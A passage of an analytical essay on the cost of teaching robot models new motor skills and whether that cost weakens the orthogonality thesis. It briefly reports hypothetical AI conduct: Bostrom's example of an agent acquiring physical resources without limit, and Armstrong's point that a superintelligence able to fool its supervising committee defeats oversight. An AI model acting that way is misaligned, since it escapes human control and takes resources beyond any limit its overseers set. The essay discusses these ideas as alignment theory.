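After fine-tuning on 50 demonstrations of a new task, the three ordinary models kept only 20 to 43 per cent of their earlier performance on seven tasks they already knew. HOST kept its old skills because its weights did not change. Saving a separate copy of the model for each task also avoids this loss, and Sahoo and colleagues did this for their five tasks. But the robot must then choose the right copy, and may have to switch copies during a longer job.

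Another system, CapPro, had more mixed results. In *One-Shot Human Video-Guided Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), Chen, Wu and colleagues (not the Chen who led the HOST project) tested it on 26 simulated tasks that were not in its training data. A single human video raised its success rate from 10.5 to 29.5 per cent.

On four new tasks with a real robot, one video raised average success from 45 to 72.5 per cent. Two of the tasks were close variations on the training tasks, and the model without video already succeeded in 90 per cent of trials. It always failed at the other two, which were further from the training tasks. With video, CapPro folded trousers in seven of ten trials, after earlier training on folding a short-sleeved garment, but sorted workpieces into the right containers in only two of ten. One video therefore helped most when the robot already had a similar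 skill.

Neither system can learn from a video how hard the person is pressing. Chen's HOST team suggests recording contact forces with touch-sensitive gloves, which would add to the cost of each demonstration.

### Ten steps in a row

As with long computer tasks, failures add up when a short task is one step in a longer job. Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pretraining to Proficiency*, estimate the chance of completing a job with N steps as

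P(success) ≈ p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N

where p₁ is the chance that the first step succeeds, and so on. The table applies this to a job with ten equally difficult steps, using GEN-1.5's success rates of 59 and 83 per cent and GEN-1's 99 per cent. The last column allows one extra try at each step:

| Success at each step | Ten steps without retries | Ten steps with one retry each |
|---|---|---|
| 59% | 0.5% | 16% |
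| 83% | 16% | 75% |
| 99% | 90% | 99.9% |

These figures assume the steps are independent. The retry column also assumes the robot detects every failure and the second try starts from the same conditions as the first. In practice, a dropped glass may break, and a robot may not detect that its gripper is empty.

Mistakes also tend to lead to larger ones because, as Physical Intelligence explains, even a small error puts the robot in a slightly unfamiliar situation. A step that seems successful can also make the next one harder. In Su's experiments, a robot could pick up an earbud but hold it at an angle that made it hard to put into its case.

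A robot that can recover from its own mistakes may do much better than the simple formula predicts. Generalist reports that GEN-1 packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row without intervention. If it had succeeded 99 per cent of the time and never recovered from a failure, the chance of such a run would be about one in 72 million. It must have been far more reliable than 99 per cent on this task, or have corrected some failures without help.

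Performing a skill reliably can take much more training than performing it occasionally, so the training needed to reach 60 per cent success is a poor guide to the training needed to reach 99 per cent. On LIBERO's Spatial suite, increasing the demonstrations from 25 to 50 cut π0.5's failure rate from 25 per cent to 5.8 per cent, but increasing them to 432 only cut it to 2.8 per cent. In the bread-roll task, success levelled off at 75 to 80 per cent.

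### Practice on the robot

Demonstrations may stop helping because they are imprecise or inconsistent. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues at Physical Intelligence argue in *RL Token* (2026) that VLAs often have trouble with the "last millimeter", such as the final alignment of a screwdriver with a screw. Reinforcement learning can improve on the demonstrations by having the robot practise the difficult part.

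Practising with a whole VLA would require too much data and computation to be quick. Xu and colleagues therefore keep the VLA unchanged after some initial fine-tuning, and train two much smaller networks:

1. The VLA proposes a short sequence of movements. An added component compresses what the VLA has computed about the scene into a small set of numbers, called the RL token.
2. One small network uses the token, the robot's joint positions and the proposed movements to produce a corrected sequence.
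3. After the attempt, a person marks it as a success or failure.
4. The other small network learns from these results to estimate which corrections are likely to succeed. The first network then shifts towards those corrections, while training keeps it close to the VLA's proposals.

The robot starts from reasonable movements, so it wastes less time on useless ones. Xu and colleagues tested the method on installing a screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in a charger and an Ethernet cable. These tasks can require precision of a millimetre or less. After minutes to a few hours of practice, the robot completed the hardest part of a task up to three times as fast as before. On some tasks, it became faster than a person steering it. Success at one difficult screw task rose from 20 to 65 per cent. These results also come from a company.

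Su and colleagues further reduced the training needed by practising only the steps that fail most often. Suppose a job has nine steps that each succeed 99 per cent of the time and one that succeeds 50 per cent of the time. The whole job succeeds about 46 per cent of the time. Raising the weak step to 95 per cent would raise that to about 87 per cent, while making the other nine perfect would raise it only to 50 per cent.

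A system called PARTS gives a robot a separate reward for each difficult step. If the robot inserts an earbud correctly but fails later, it can still learn from the insertion. A small network adds limited corrections to the movements of the robot-control model π0.5, which still handles the rest of the job. After tens of minutes of practice per job on average, the success rate for complete jobs rose from 32 to 61 per cent on a two-armed robot and from 50 to 95 per cent on a single arm. The jobs included inserting earbuds and a cable, and sorting Lego bricks of an unfamiliar size.

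GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 also helped reduce the human work by writing programs that determine when the correction network should take over, check whether a step has succeeded, and prepare the next attempt. People still had to find the weak steps, define success and sometimes put the objects back, and robot practice time does not include this work.

Other forms of reinforcement learning have improved robots too. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) reports that training with feedback from a world model raised the average success rate on four real-robot tasks from 43.4 to 75.1 per cent. Results ranged from 48.9 per cent on an object-pushing task to 100 per cent on one with a toy duck.

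Recap, Physical Intelligence's method for broader improvement, trains the whole VLA. It more than doubled the amount of work robots completed on long jobs such as making espresso and folding laundry. But Physical Intelligence says Recap relies on large-scale data collection, whereas the RL token method needs only minutes or hours of experience to improve a precise movement. A few hours of practice is therefore plausibly enough for one difficult part of a job, but probably too little to make a long and varied job reliable.

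Customers may also need several rounds of training. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes companies collecting demonstrations, training a model, testing it, and using its failures to decide what to collect next. One company, Almond, spent four days on this process to get a robot to smooth the edges of spacers used in its own assembly. Those four days include training and testing as well as data collection, so they are not directly comparable with GEN-1's one hour of robot data.

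### Sharing the cost of pretraining

The average training cost of a skill depends on how many skills share the motor pretraining:

C = F/n + m

F is the cost of pretraining, n is the number of skills that benefit from it, and m is the average adaptation cost at a stated success rate. GEN-1 gives rough values for F and m, with half a million hours of pretraining data and about one hour of robot data for 99 per cent success on selected tasks. The result depends almost entirely on n:

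| Skills that share the pretraining | Pretraining per skill | Adaptation per skill | Total per skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83,333 hours | 1 hour | 83,334 hours |
| 1,000 | 500 hours | 1 hour | 501 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 hours | 1 hour | 1.5 hours |

The first row uses the six tasks that Generalist showed GEN-1 repeating for long periods. The other two rows are illustrations, because nobody has demonstrated a thousand skills at 99 per cent with this model, let alone a million. For someone who already has the pretrained model, one more skill needs only m, whatever n is. The share of F matters when a company is deciding whether to pretrain a model.

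Pretraining is not always the cheaper choice. Xu and colleagues note that earlier systems learned tasks with a lot of physical contact within hours of robot time. These systems trained small networks with the help of demonstrations and human corrections, without using a VLA. If learning a skill without shared motor pretraining costs s hours, pretraining saves time only when

n > F / (s − m)

With GEN-1's figures, that means more than about 55,600 skills if s is 10 hours, or about 5,050 if s is 100. But s may be much higher for some tasks. GEN-0 without pretraining averaged only 19 per cent, and more data for each task might not have raised that to 99.

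More pretraining can also reduce m. Generalist reports that in some tests, GEN-1 matched GEN-0 with a tenth of the task-specific data and training steps. Spread over a million skills, another 500,000 hours of pretraining would add half an hour per skill, so it would save time if it reduced m by more than half an hour. Spread over only a thousand skills, it would add 500 hours per skill, far more than it could save if m were one hour. It might still be worthwhile if it made new tasks possible or existing ones more reliable. The GR00T results show that newer models with more pretraining do not always have a lower m.

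The formula treats different kinds of hours as equal. Most of F comes from people wearing recording devices while they work, and m comes from a robot doing a particular task. An hour of robot time may cost much more. Neither figure includes computation or engineers' time, and GEN-1.5 had been training for more than eight months when Generalist announced it.

The value of n is also hard to define. Folding shirts and folding trousers could count as one skill or two, and a model that learns the first may need little training for the second. Counting every small variation as a skill would increase n and make the average training per skill look low. Only skills that benefit from the pretraining should count. Data from people using two-fingered grippers, for example, might do little to prepare a robot to play the piano.

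Even m may include some training that several skills can share. GEN-1's pretraining data came only from people, so the model had to learn about the robot's body as well as the task from its hour of robot data. A second task on the same robot might need less than an hour if the model keeps what it learned about the body. Generalist's results do not separate the data needed to learn the body from the data needed to learn the task.

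### Adaptation costs by kind of skill

The measured adaptation costs range from a few seconds to a few hours, but the success rates differ too much for a direct comparison:

| Kind of skill | Adaptation cost per task | Success | Confidence in the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short simulated tasks (π0.5 on LIBERO Spatial) | About 5 demonstrations | 94% | High in simulation, low for real robots |
| Short tasks from one movement recording (GEN-1.5) | 3 to 12 seconds of data | 59% | Fairly low: the company tested ten tasks it chose |
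| Short tasks after brief fine-tuning (GEN-1.5) | 5 minutes of data and 10 training steps | 83% | Fairly low, for the same reason |
| New tasks from one human video (HOST) | 29 seconds of video | 62% | Moderate: many tasks, but one type of robot |
| Household tasks with several stages (π0.5 in *TANDEM*) | 20 demonstrations | 60% | Moderate: a university test of five tasks on one type of robot |
| Repetitive packing, folding and servicing (GEN-1) | About 1 hour of robot data | 99% | Fairly low: the company selected the tasks |
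| Screw insertion (RL token method) | Some demonstrations, then up to a few hours of practice | 65% | Fairly low: a company result for one difficult task |
| Jobs with a few difficult steps (PARTS) | Some demonstrations, then tens of minutes of practice | 61% and 95% | Moderate: three jobs on two types of robot |

The table suggests that a pretrained robot can learn many ordinary tasks to a modest standard with minutes or hours of extra work, but it does not support a single figure for all new physical skills. The 99 per cent figure matters most for useful work, and is among those that most need testing by people outside the company.

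These studies do not cover sport, surgery or crafts that people take years to learn, so those skills have no row in the table. Estimating how much training they need from the figures above would be risky, because reinforcement learning needs many attempts with clear results. A robot that takes 30 seconds to try plugging in a cable can make up to 120 attempts in an hour and learn immediately whether each one worked. Someone bottling jam may have to wait weeks to find out which lids leaked, and a surgical robot cannot learn by repeatedly failing on patients. Better simulators or early signs of success could help, but without them such skills would probably need much more than an hour of data, even for a robot that already moves well.

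## Whether the cost of skill makes some goals harder to pursue

Generalist's pretrained robots needed about an hour of extra data to learn to pack phones reliably. An agent that only writes letters does not need that data. Under the strong orthogonality thesis, the only difference in difficulty between agents with different goals is the difficulty of the goals themselves, so whether the extra hour counts against the thesis depends on whether learning to pack phones is part of the goal's difficulty.

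### The objection in steps

Suppose again that one agent wants to write persuasive letters about jars and another wants to open jars. The objection goes as follows:

1. Both agents have the same text-derived world model, and an agent that has only this model lacks certain skills, such as turning a lid.
2. Opening jars takes those skills, and writing letters does not.
3. Acquiring a skill takes data, practice and computation.
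4. The jar opener therefore costs more to build than the letter writer or, at the same cost, pursues its goal less well.
5. The strong thesis rules out such a difference, so it is false.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) offers a way to make "less well" precise. It treats an agent as a policy that takes in a goal and everything that has happened so far, and outputs an action. Each agent has a failure rate δ and a maximum goal depth n, where depth measures how complex a goal is. For every goal up to that depth,

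P(the agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent succeeds)

If the best possible controller for a robot hand always opened the jar and an agent opened it 59 per cent of the time, δ would have to be at least 0.41. The letter writer might need a δ of only 0.05 for a goal of the same depth. This measure reflects the agent's lack of skill rather than the difficulty of the goal, because a glued-on lid would defeat the best possible agent too.

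### Testing the premises

The first premise is true of a model that has learned only from text, but is becoming less true of frontier models. GPT-6 Astra, for example, controlled simulated robots far better than GPT-5.5. The missing skills also reflect how people build agents at a particular time, whereas the thesis concerns every possible design. Arbital gives the example of AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that can care only about its own sensory data. Its inability to want large diamonds to exist does not refute the thesis, because an agent with some other design could want that.

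The premise also depends on what intelligence means. The thesis comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which holds that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go with nearly any final goal, meaning one an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends. By that definition, the jar opener can be clumsy and still be as intelligent as the letter writer, so the objection hardly affects his version of the thesis.

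The objection has more force against Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence*, because it defines intelligence by how effectively an agent achieves its goals in general situations. A clumsy agent is less intelligent by that standard. However, when Armstrong defines human-level AI, he allows the list of tasks to be limited to those an AI could do over the internet, "to avoid worrying about robot bodies and such-like". His argument about human-level AI can therefore leave out the tasks that cause the problem.

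The second premise holds less well for more ambitious goals. In one of Bostrom's examples, an agent wants only to calculate digits of pi. A modest version of this goal needs a computer but no hands. But an agent that wants as many digits as possible would benefit from more computers, and Bostrom argues that it would have reason to acquire physical resources without limit. That would require mining metal and assembling machines. A letter writer with unlimited ambitions would face the same work, so the difference between the two goals shrinks as they grow, though it remains for limited goals such as writing ten letters or opening ten jars.

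The third premise is well supported for the skills researchers have measured. If the first three premises hold, the fourth follows for limited goals. The dispute is mainly about the last step.

### Difficulty that belongs to the goal

Suppose aliens offer a fortune for every watch that someone repairs. A person who has never repaired a watch would have to learn the craft to earn the money. An equally inexperienced agent that wanted repaired watches for their own sake would have to learn it too, and neither would have an advantage.

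The strong thesis rests on a comparison between an agent that wants open jars and one that opens them for money. The objection instead compares a jar opener with a letter writer. If the first two agents both lack the skill, both have to acquire it. The difficulty comes from opening jars, whatever the agent's reason for doing it, so step 5 does not follow.

If defenders could attribute every inconvenient difficulty to the goal, however, no evidence could count against the thesis. Arbital's entry addresses this problem by describing the thesis as "empirically-true-in-practice, not true-by-definition" and exempting only the difficulty of finding external actions that achieve external results. Other difficulties would count against the thesis. For example, an agent might be able to keep wanting paperclips only if a defect stopped it from noticing how pointless they were. An agent without that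 defect, paid to make paperclips, could then make more of them.

So the thesis still makes a claim that could be false. In principle, someone could give two agents the same body, data and computer, have one want the result and the other work for pay, and see whether the first did worse because it wanted the result. In a discussion below the entry, Yudkowsky says he would count the thesis as true if a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95 per cent as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources.

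Learning to turn a lid seems to fall under the exemption, because training a controller is a way of finding the right external actions. Learning to play Minecraft is harder to classify. *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis* describes training agents to play the game by reinforcement learning. Rewarding an agent only for beating the game fails in practice. Agents rewarded for exploring and finding resources are much more likely to win, even though their rewards don't measure winning.

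Here the outcome is the same and only the reward differs, so the game's difficulty cannot explain the gap. The post concludes that reinforcement learning is a "non-orthogonal architecture". Similarly, regripping emerged reliably in the jar robot's training only after the researchers relaxed the reward. But an agent with a different design could aim to win and explore in order to do so, as human players do. The example is good evidence that one training method favours some goals over others, but only weak evidence that this is true of all possible agents.

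A sceptic in the Arbital discussion argues that the thesis can be "true-but-useless" when people defend it and "useful-but-implausible" when they apply it, and that they may not notice the switch. He also thinks the argument about searching for actions compares how hard goals are to achieve, when the question was how hard they are to hold.

The complaint is partly right. The version of the thesis that survives the objection about skill does not address which agents are practical to build, so it would not help a company decide whether its next product should write letters or open jars. But it still contradicts some people's view that an agent must be bad at thinking because its goal is trivial or cruel.

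### Skills as means

*Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* introduces the distinction between means and ends with the example of driving to the supermarket for chocolate. People usually don't go if they know the chocolate has sold out. The trip is worth making only for the chocolate, but being able to drive would be just as useful for buying milk.

Motor skills can likewise serve opposite goals. Building a machine and taking it apart for its components both require grasping small parts, lining up a screwdriver and holding one piece steady while moving another. A robot that lacks these skills is badly equipped for both tasks. π0.7 showed some of this flexibility when it followed an instruction to throw dishes away, although the robots in its training data saved them.

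Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* applies the idea to a long plan. An agent that wants paperclips needs matter, so it decides to build space probes. To build them it has to gather materials, which leads it to lay rails for a cart of titanium. After 25 levels of subgoals, it has to "move the left controller upward". An agent that wanted to hoard titanium for its own sake would make the same movement. Most of the thinking goes into steps like these, and for most of them the planner can almost ignore what the titanium is for. The page argues that even if one final goal made planning take 5 per cent more work, competent agents could do the extra work.

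That page answers a different objection, that agents which want resources for their own sake would outcompete the rest, and it assumes that the agent can move the controller. It therefore gives a reason to think that low-level skills take the same effort to learn whatever the goal, but not that this effort is small.

Sharing matters because skills combine. An agent with 100 skills could in principle carry out 100¹⁰ ten-step sequences. Nearly all of them would be useless, but the number of goals the agent can achieve can still grow much faster than the number of skills somebody has to develop.

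However, different goals require somewhat different skills. Building a machine requires fitting its parts together to within a fraction of a millimetre, whereas someone who wants it destroyed and doesn't care about the parts can use a hammer. General-purpose models are weakest at precise work, so a lack of skill could make goals that require care harder to pursue than goals that tolerate rough handling. Paid agents would also find the careful goals harder, so the strong thesis still holds, but the difference could matter a great deal in practice.

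### Two orders for one robot

The formula C = F/n + m shows how much one missing skill can add to the cost of an order. Suppose a company receives two orders, each with ten steps that are equally easy to plan. The first order is to put parts into trays, and the company's robot already has every skill it needs. The second order has nine of the same steps, but the tenth is to seat a connector, which the robot cannot yet do.

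The difference between the orders is the effort of learning that skill. For GEN-1, F is 500,000 hours of pretraining data and m is one hour of data for the task. GEN-1 learned packing and folding with that much data, so a connector could need more. The last column of the table gives the amount of other work at which learning the skill would add 5 per cent to the total, a hypothetical figure taken from Arbital.

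| The company's situation | Cost of the new skill | Other work at which this adds 5% |
|---|---|---|
| It already has the pretrained model | 1 hour | 20 hours |
| It trains a small network for this skill alone, assumed to take 100 hours | 100 hours | 2,000 hours |
| It pays for pretraining that 1,000 skills share | 501 hours | 10,020 hours |
| It pays for pretraining and uses it for this skill only | 500,001 hours | about 10 million hours |

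The same goal can be almost as cheap as the other or prohibitively expensive, depending on what the company already has. If the agent wanted the connector seated for its own sake, the cost in each row would stay the same. A critic can answer that a company choosing which agent to build cares which row it is in, and that it can't learn this from the strong thesis.

### Learning, buying and hiring

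An agent does not need to start with every skill its goal requires. It can make learning a subgoal, as a person might learn to drive to visit a relative. Arbital makes this argument about science. A paperclip maximiser with no curiosity could still do research well, as long as it understood that the results would lead to more paperclips.

Bostrom suggests that advanced software agents might also "download skills". This is plausible for robots with the same body, because a trained network is a file that can be copied, so many robots could use the result of one training run. AI systems can already do some of the work of acquiring a skill, as Astra did with its piano program.

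Buying a machine is another option, since a factory that fills jars can fit the lids without anything resembling a hand. But Bostrom points out that, besides paying for new technology, the buyer has to learn how to use it and connect it to existing equipment. An agent that cares mainly about the near future, or needs the machine only once, may have good reason not to buy it.

The jar opener could also ask someone in writing to open the jars. It would then need writing skill, which a world model learned from text supports well, instead of a motor skill that such a model lacks. Bostrom notes that people can often rely on others' skill and expertise, and that an agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own. He compares such an agent to the larva of a sea squirt, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself and then digests part of its brain.

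Armstrong also separates goals from abilities, but inside one AI. His model is a capable person with a gun to his head. That person will work hard at nearly anything the gunman demands, so his abilities serve someone else's goal. In the proposed AI, one part has the abilities and tries to avoid punishment, while the other only has to check whether its goal is being met. A company and its employee would also work as a model, with pay instead of threats. Armstrong concludes that people could probably give a human-level AI nearly any goal that is easy to measure.

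Armstrong observes that threatening someone with a gun does not change what they are able to do. Someone who has never played the piano still could not play a nocturne. Threatening or hiring people can put existing skills to use for a goal, but it does not create skills that no person or machine has.

### The limits of delegation

Speed is one limit on what an agent can do with outside help. Once a jar has slipped off a table, there is no time to send for help, so the agent must have foreseen the need and arranged for a skilled person or a fast controller beforehand. An agent that takes half a minute to respond also cannot direct someone's hand while they balance a pole.

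Money also limits hiring, because a worker must be paid for every job, while most of the cost of a robot's skill is paid once. If training the skill takes C hours and a hired person needs h hours for each job, hiring takes less time for up to C/h jobs. If a person opens a jar in one minute and the robot's running costs are ignored, hiring takes less time for up to 60 jars when training takes one hour, and for up to about 30,000 when it takes 501 hours. This again treats an hour of robot data as equal to an hour of a person's work, which it may not be.

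The agent also has to judge work that it cannot do itself. Armstrong's overseer needs little intelligence, but it must be able to tell whether the goal has been met. It is easy to check that a jar is open, but it may take weeks to find out whether one is sealed.

Du and colleagues' tests of AI critics suggest how much bad work an agent might approve. Claude Fable 5.2 accepted 28 per cent of failed robot actions, and Astra accepted 7 per cent. Suppose a hired worker does 80 per cent of jobs properly, and the agent approves all the good work and the same share of bad work as one of these critics. About 6.6 per cent of the approved jobs would then be faulty with Fable's error rate, and 1.8 per cent with Astra's. The true figures would be higher if the faults were harder to see than a robot's mistakes, or if the worker knew what the agent tended to miss.

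People choosing a surgeon have to judge a skill they lack, so they rely on qualifications, records of past results and second opinions. An agent could do the same. Armstrong considers an extreme case, in which a committee of human-level AIs supervises a superintelligence. He accepts that supervision fails if the system is capable enough to fool any such committee.

Some goals specify who has to act. An agent that wants to play a nocturne itself can't achieve that by hiring a pianist. Arbital's entry makes an exception for goals that require a particular way of thinking and not just a result, such as making paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips. Playing the nocturne oneself is a less peculiar goal, because who pressed the keys is an ordinary fact about the world. The agent can't delegate the playing, but it can practise, and anyone whom aliens paid to play the piece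 personally would have to practise too.

### What flexibility costs

*Orthogonality is expensive* presents a stronger challenge, but only to *orthogonality at runtime*, the claim that a single agent can switch between arbitrary goals while it is operating. The post does not challenge *orthogonality in design*, the claim that people can construct an agent for any goal.

An agent could switch goals freely if it had separate parts for predicting results (a world model), ranking them (a reward function) and choosing the best action (a planner). Yudkowsky's argument fits such an agent well, since replacing its goal would leave its predictions intact. Armstrong describes a similar system built around an *Oracle*, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions. A human-level AI with any goal could ask the Oracle what each possible action would lead to, then choose the action that best served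 its goal.

But many trained systems do not have separate parts. The jar robot's network turns observations directly into movements and contains no goal that someone could replace. Training shaped those movements to suit one reward, so the same policy may be very bad for another. A system that learns only from reward may also ignore information irrelevant to that reward, and it can't recover that information later if a new goal requires it.

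Engineers accept this loss of flexibility because planning every action from scratch takes a lot of computation, and a trained policy does most of it in advance. A fully flexible agent has to learn and keep information that might matter for some possible goal, and it can't take shortcuts that work for only one. The post therefore describes a trade-off between flexibility and efficiency. The result could be a single general system, several of them, or many specialised ones, depending on how steep the trade-off is.

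Real-time skills strengthen this argument. An Oracle could correctly predict every movement of a falling pole and still be useless if each answer took a second. The agent needs a fast policy prepared in advance, which will be narrower than a planner. Goals that depend on quick reactions are therefore likely to be the hardest to switch to.

A slower planner can combine fast policies for small subgoals, such as gripping a lid. This makes a new goal easier to pursue, but the goal may still require a movement that no existing policy can produce.

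### Goals close to the training data

A commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* suggests that broadly trained models have a limited kind of orthogonality, in that they can pursue any goal that would be plausible in their training data, roughly the goals that people have. The commenter also guesses that some of this flexibility survives later reinforcement learning.

Results from robots and software fit this suggestion. π0.7 did better at tasks in its training data than at new ones, and Qwen3.8-27B did better with everyday programs than with scientific ones. However, these experiments varied the task, not the system's final goal. A model that does badly at an unfamiliar task may lack knowledge or skill that the task requires whatever the model's final goal is.

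*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that intelligence cannot be separated from values. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. The paper therefore describes intelligence as "inherently value-laden" and considers the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic. Its argument plausibly explains why a bat and a botanist know different things about a forest. It is less convincing for a model that learns from the writing of millions of people, who had many different needs and recorded far more than any one goal requires. The way organisms acquired knowledge also does not prevent engineers from building something that acquires it differently.

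*The orthogonality question is an engineering question* considers what people can achieve in practice and argues that a narrow training objective may provide too little information for a system to become generally capable. If so, an agent trained from the start only to make paperclips might never become clever enough to make many. The post treats each failure to get general intelligence from a narrow objective as evidence for this, though usually weak. Robot training gives some support, since models without broad pretraining often did very badly at single tasks.

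The argument applies more to narrow training than to narrow goals. Developers can train a model broadly and then fine-tune it for a narrow task, as they do with robot models that fold boxes. An agent trained this way could have both wide knowledge and a trivial goal.

### Possible, likely and cheap

Bostrom and Armstrong claim less about what is practical than some of their critics suppose. In a footnote, Bostrom says that a combination of goal and intelligence can be logically possible without being easy to build in practice. He thinks a superintelligence that values only digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one with human-like values. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on his later book, likewise emphasizes the words "could be" in his view that an AI could be programmed with stable and overriding final goals.

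Armstrong expects that a particular team will build the first human-level AIs using particular methods, and that it will probably aim for a narrow range of goals. For designers, he regards the orthogonality thesis mainly as a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals. He says the thesis could be wrong about the superintelligences people might build if they would all end up with one of a few goals (*convergence*), or if there are large categories of goals that none of them could have (*incompleteness*). He considers convergence very unlikely but admits that his argument is weaker against incompleteness. The objection from skill is weaker than both, since it claims only that some goals are harder to pursue, and most of Armstrong's argument does not address that claim.

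How much a higher cost matters depends on its size. In the discussion on Arbital, the AI-alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines two projects competing to control the future, with the more productive one winning. Productivity varies at random, typically by a factor of about two. If one project has a handicap that multiplies its productivity by r, its chance of winning is

P = Φ(ln r / (√2 × ln 2))

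where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value. With a 5 per cent handicap, r is 0.95 and the chance is 48 per cent, as Christiano estimated. The same formula gives 24 per cent for a project that is half as productive, and about 1 per cent for one that is a tenth as productive.

A goal may be at almost no disadvantage if it needs one more hour of robot data, but it could be far behind if it needs a skill nobody has recorded. Christiano warns that such disadvantages are easy to underestimate. He writes that people may argue one approach to AI is 10 per cent as effective as another when it is really 0.0001 per cent as effective.
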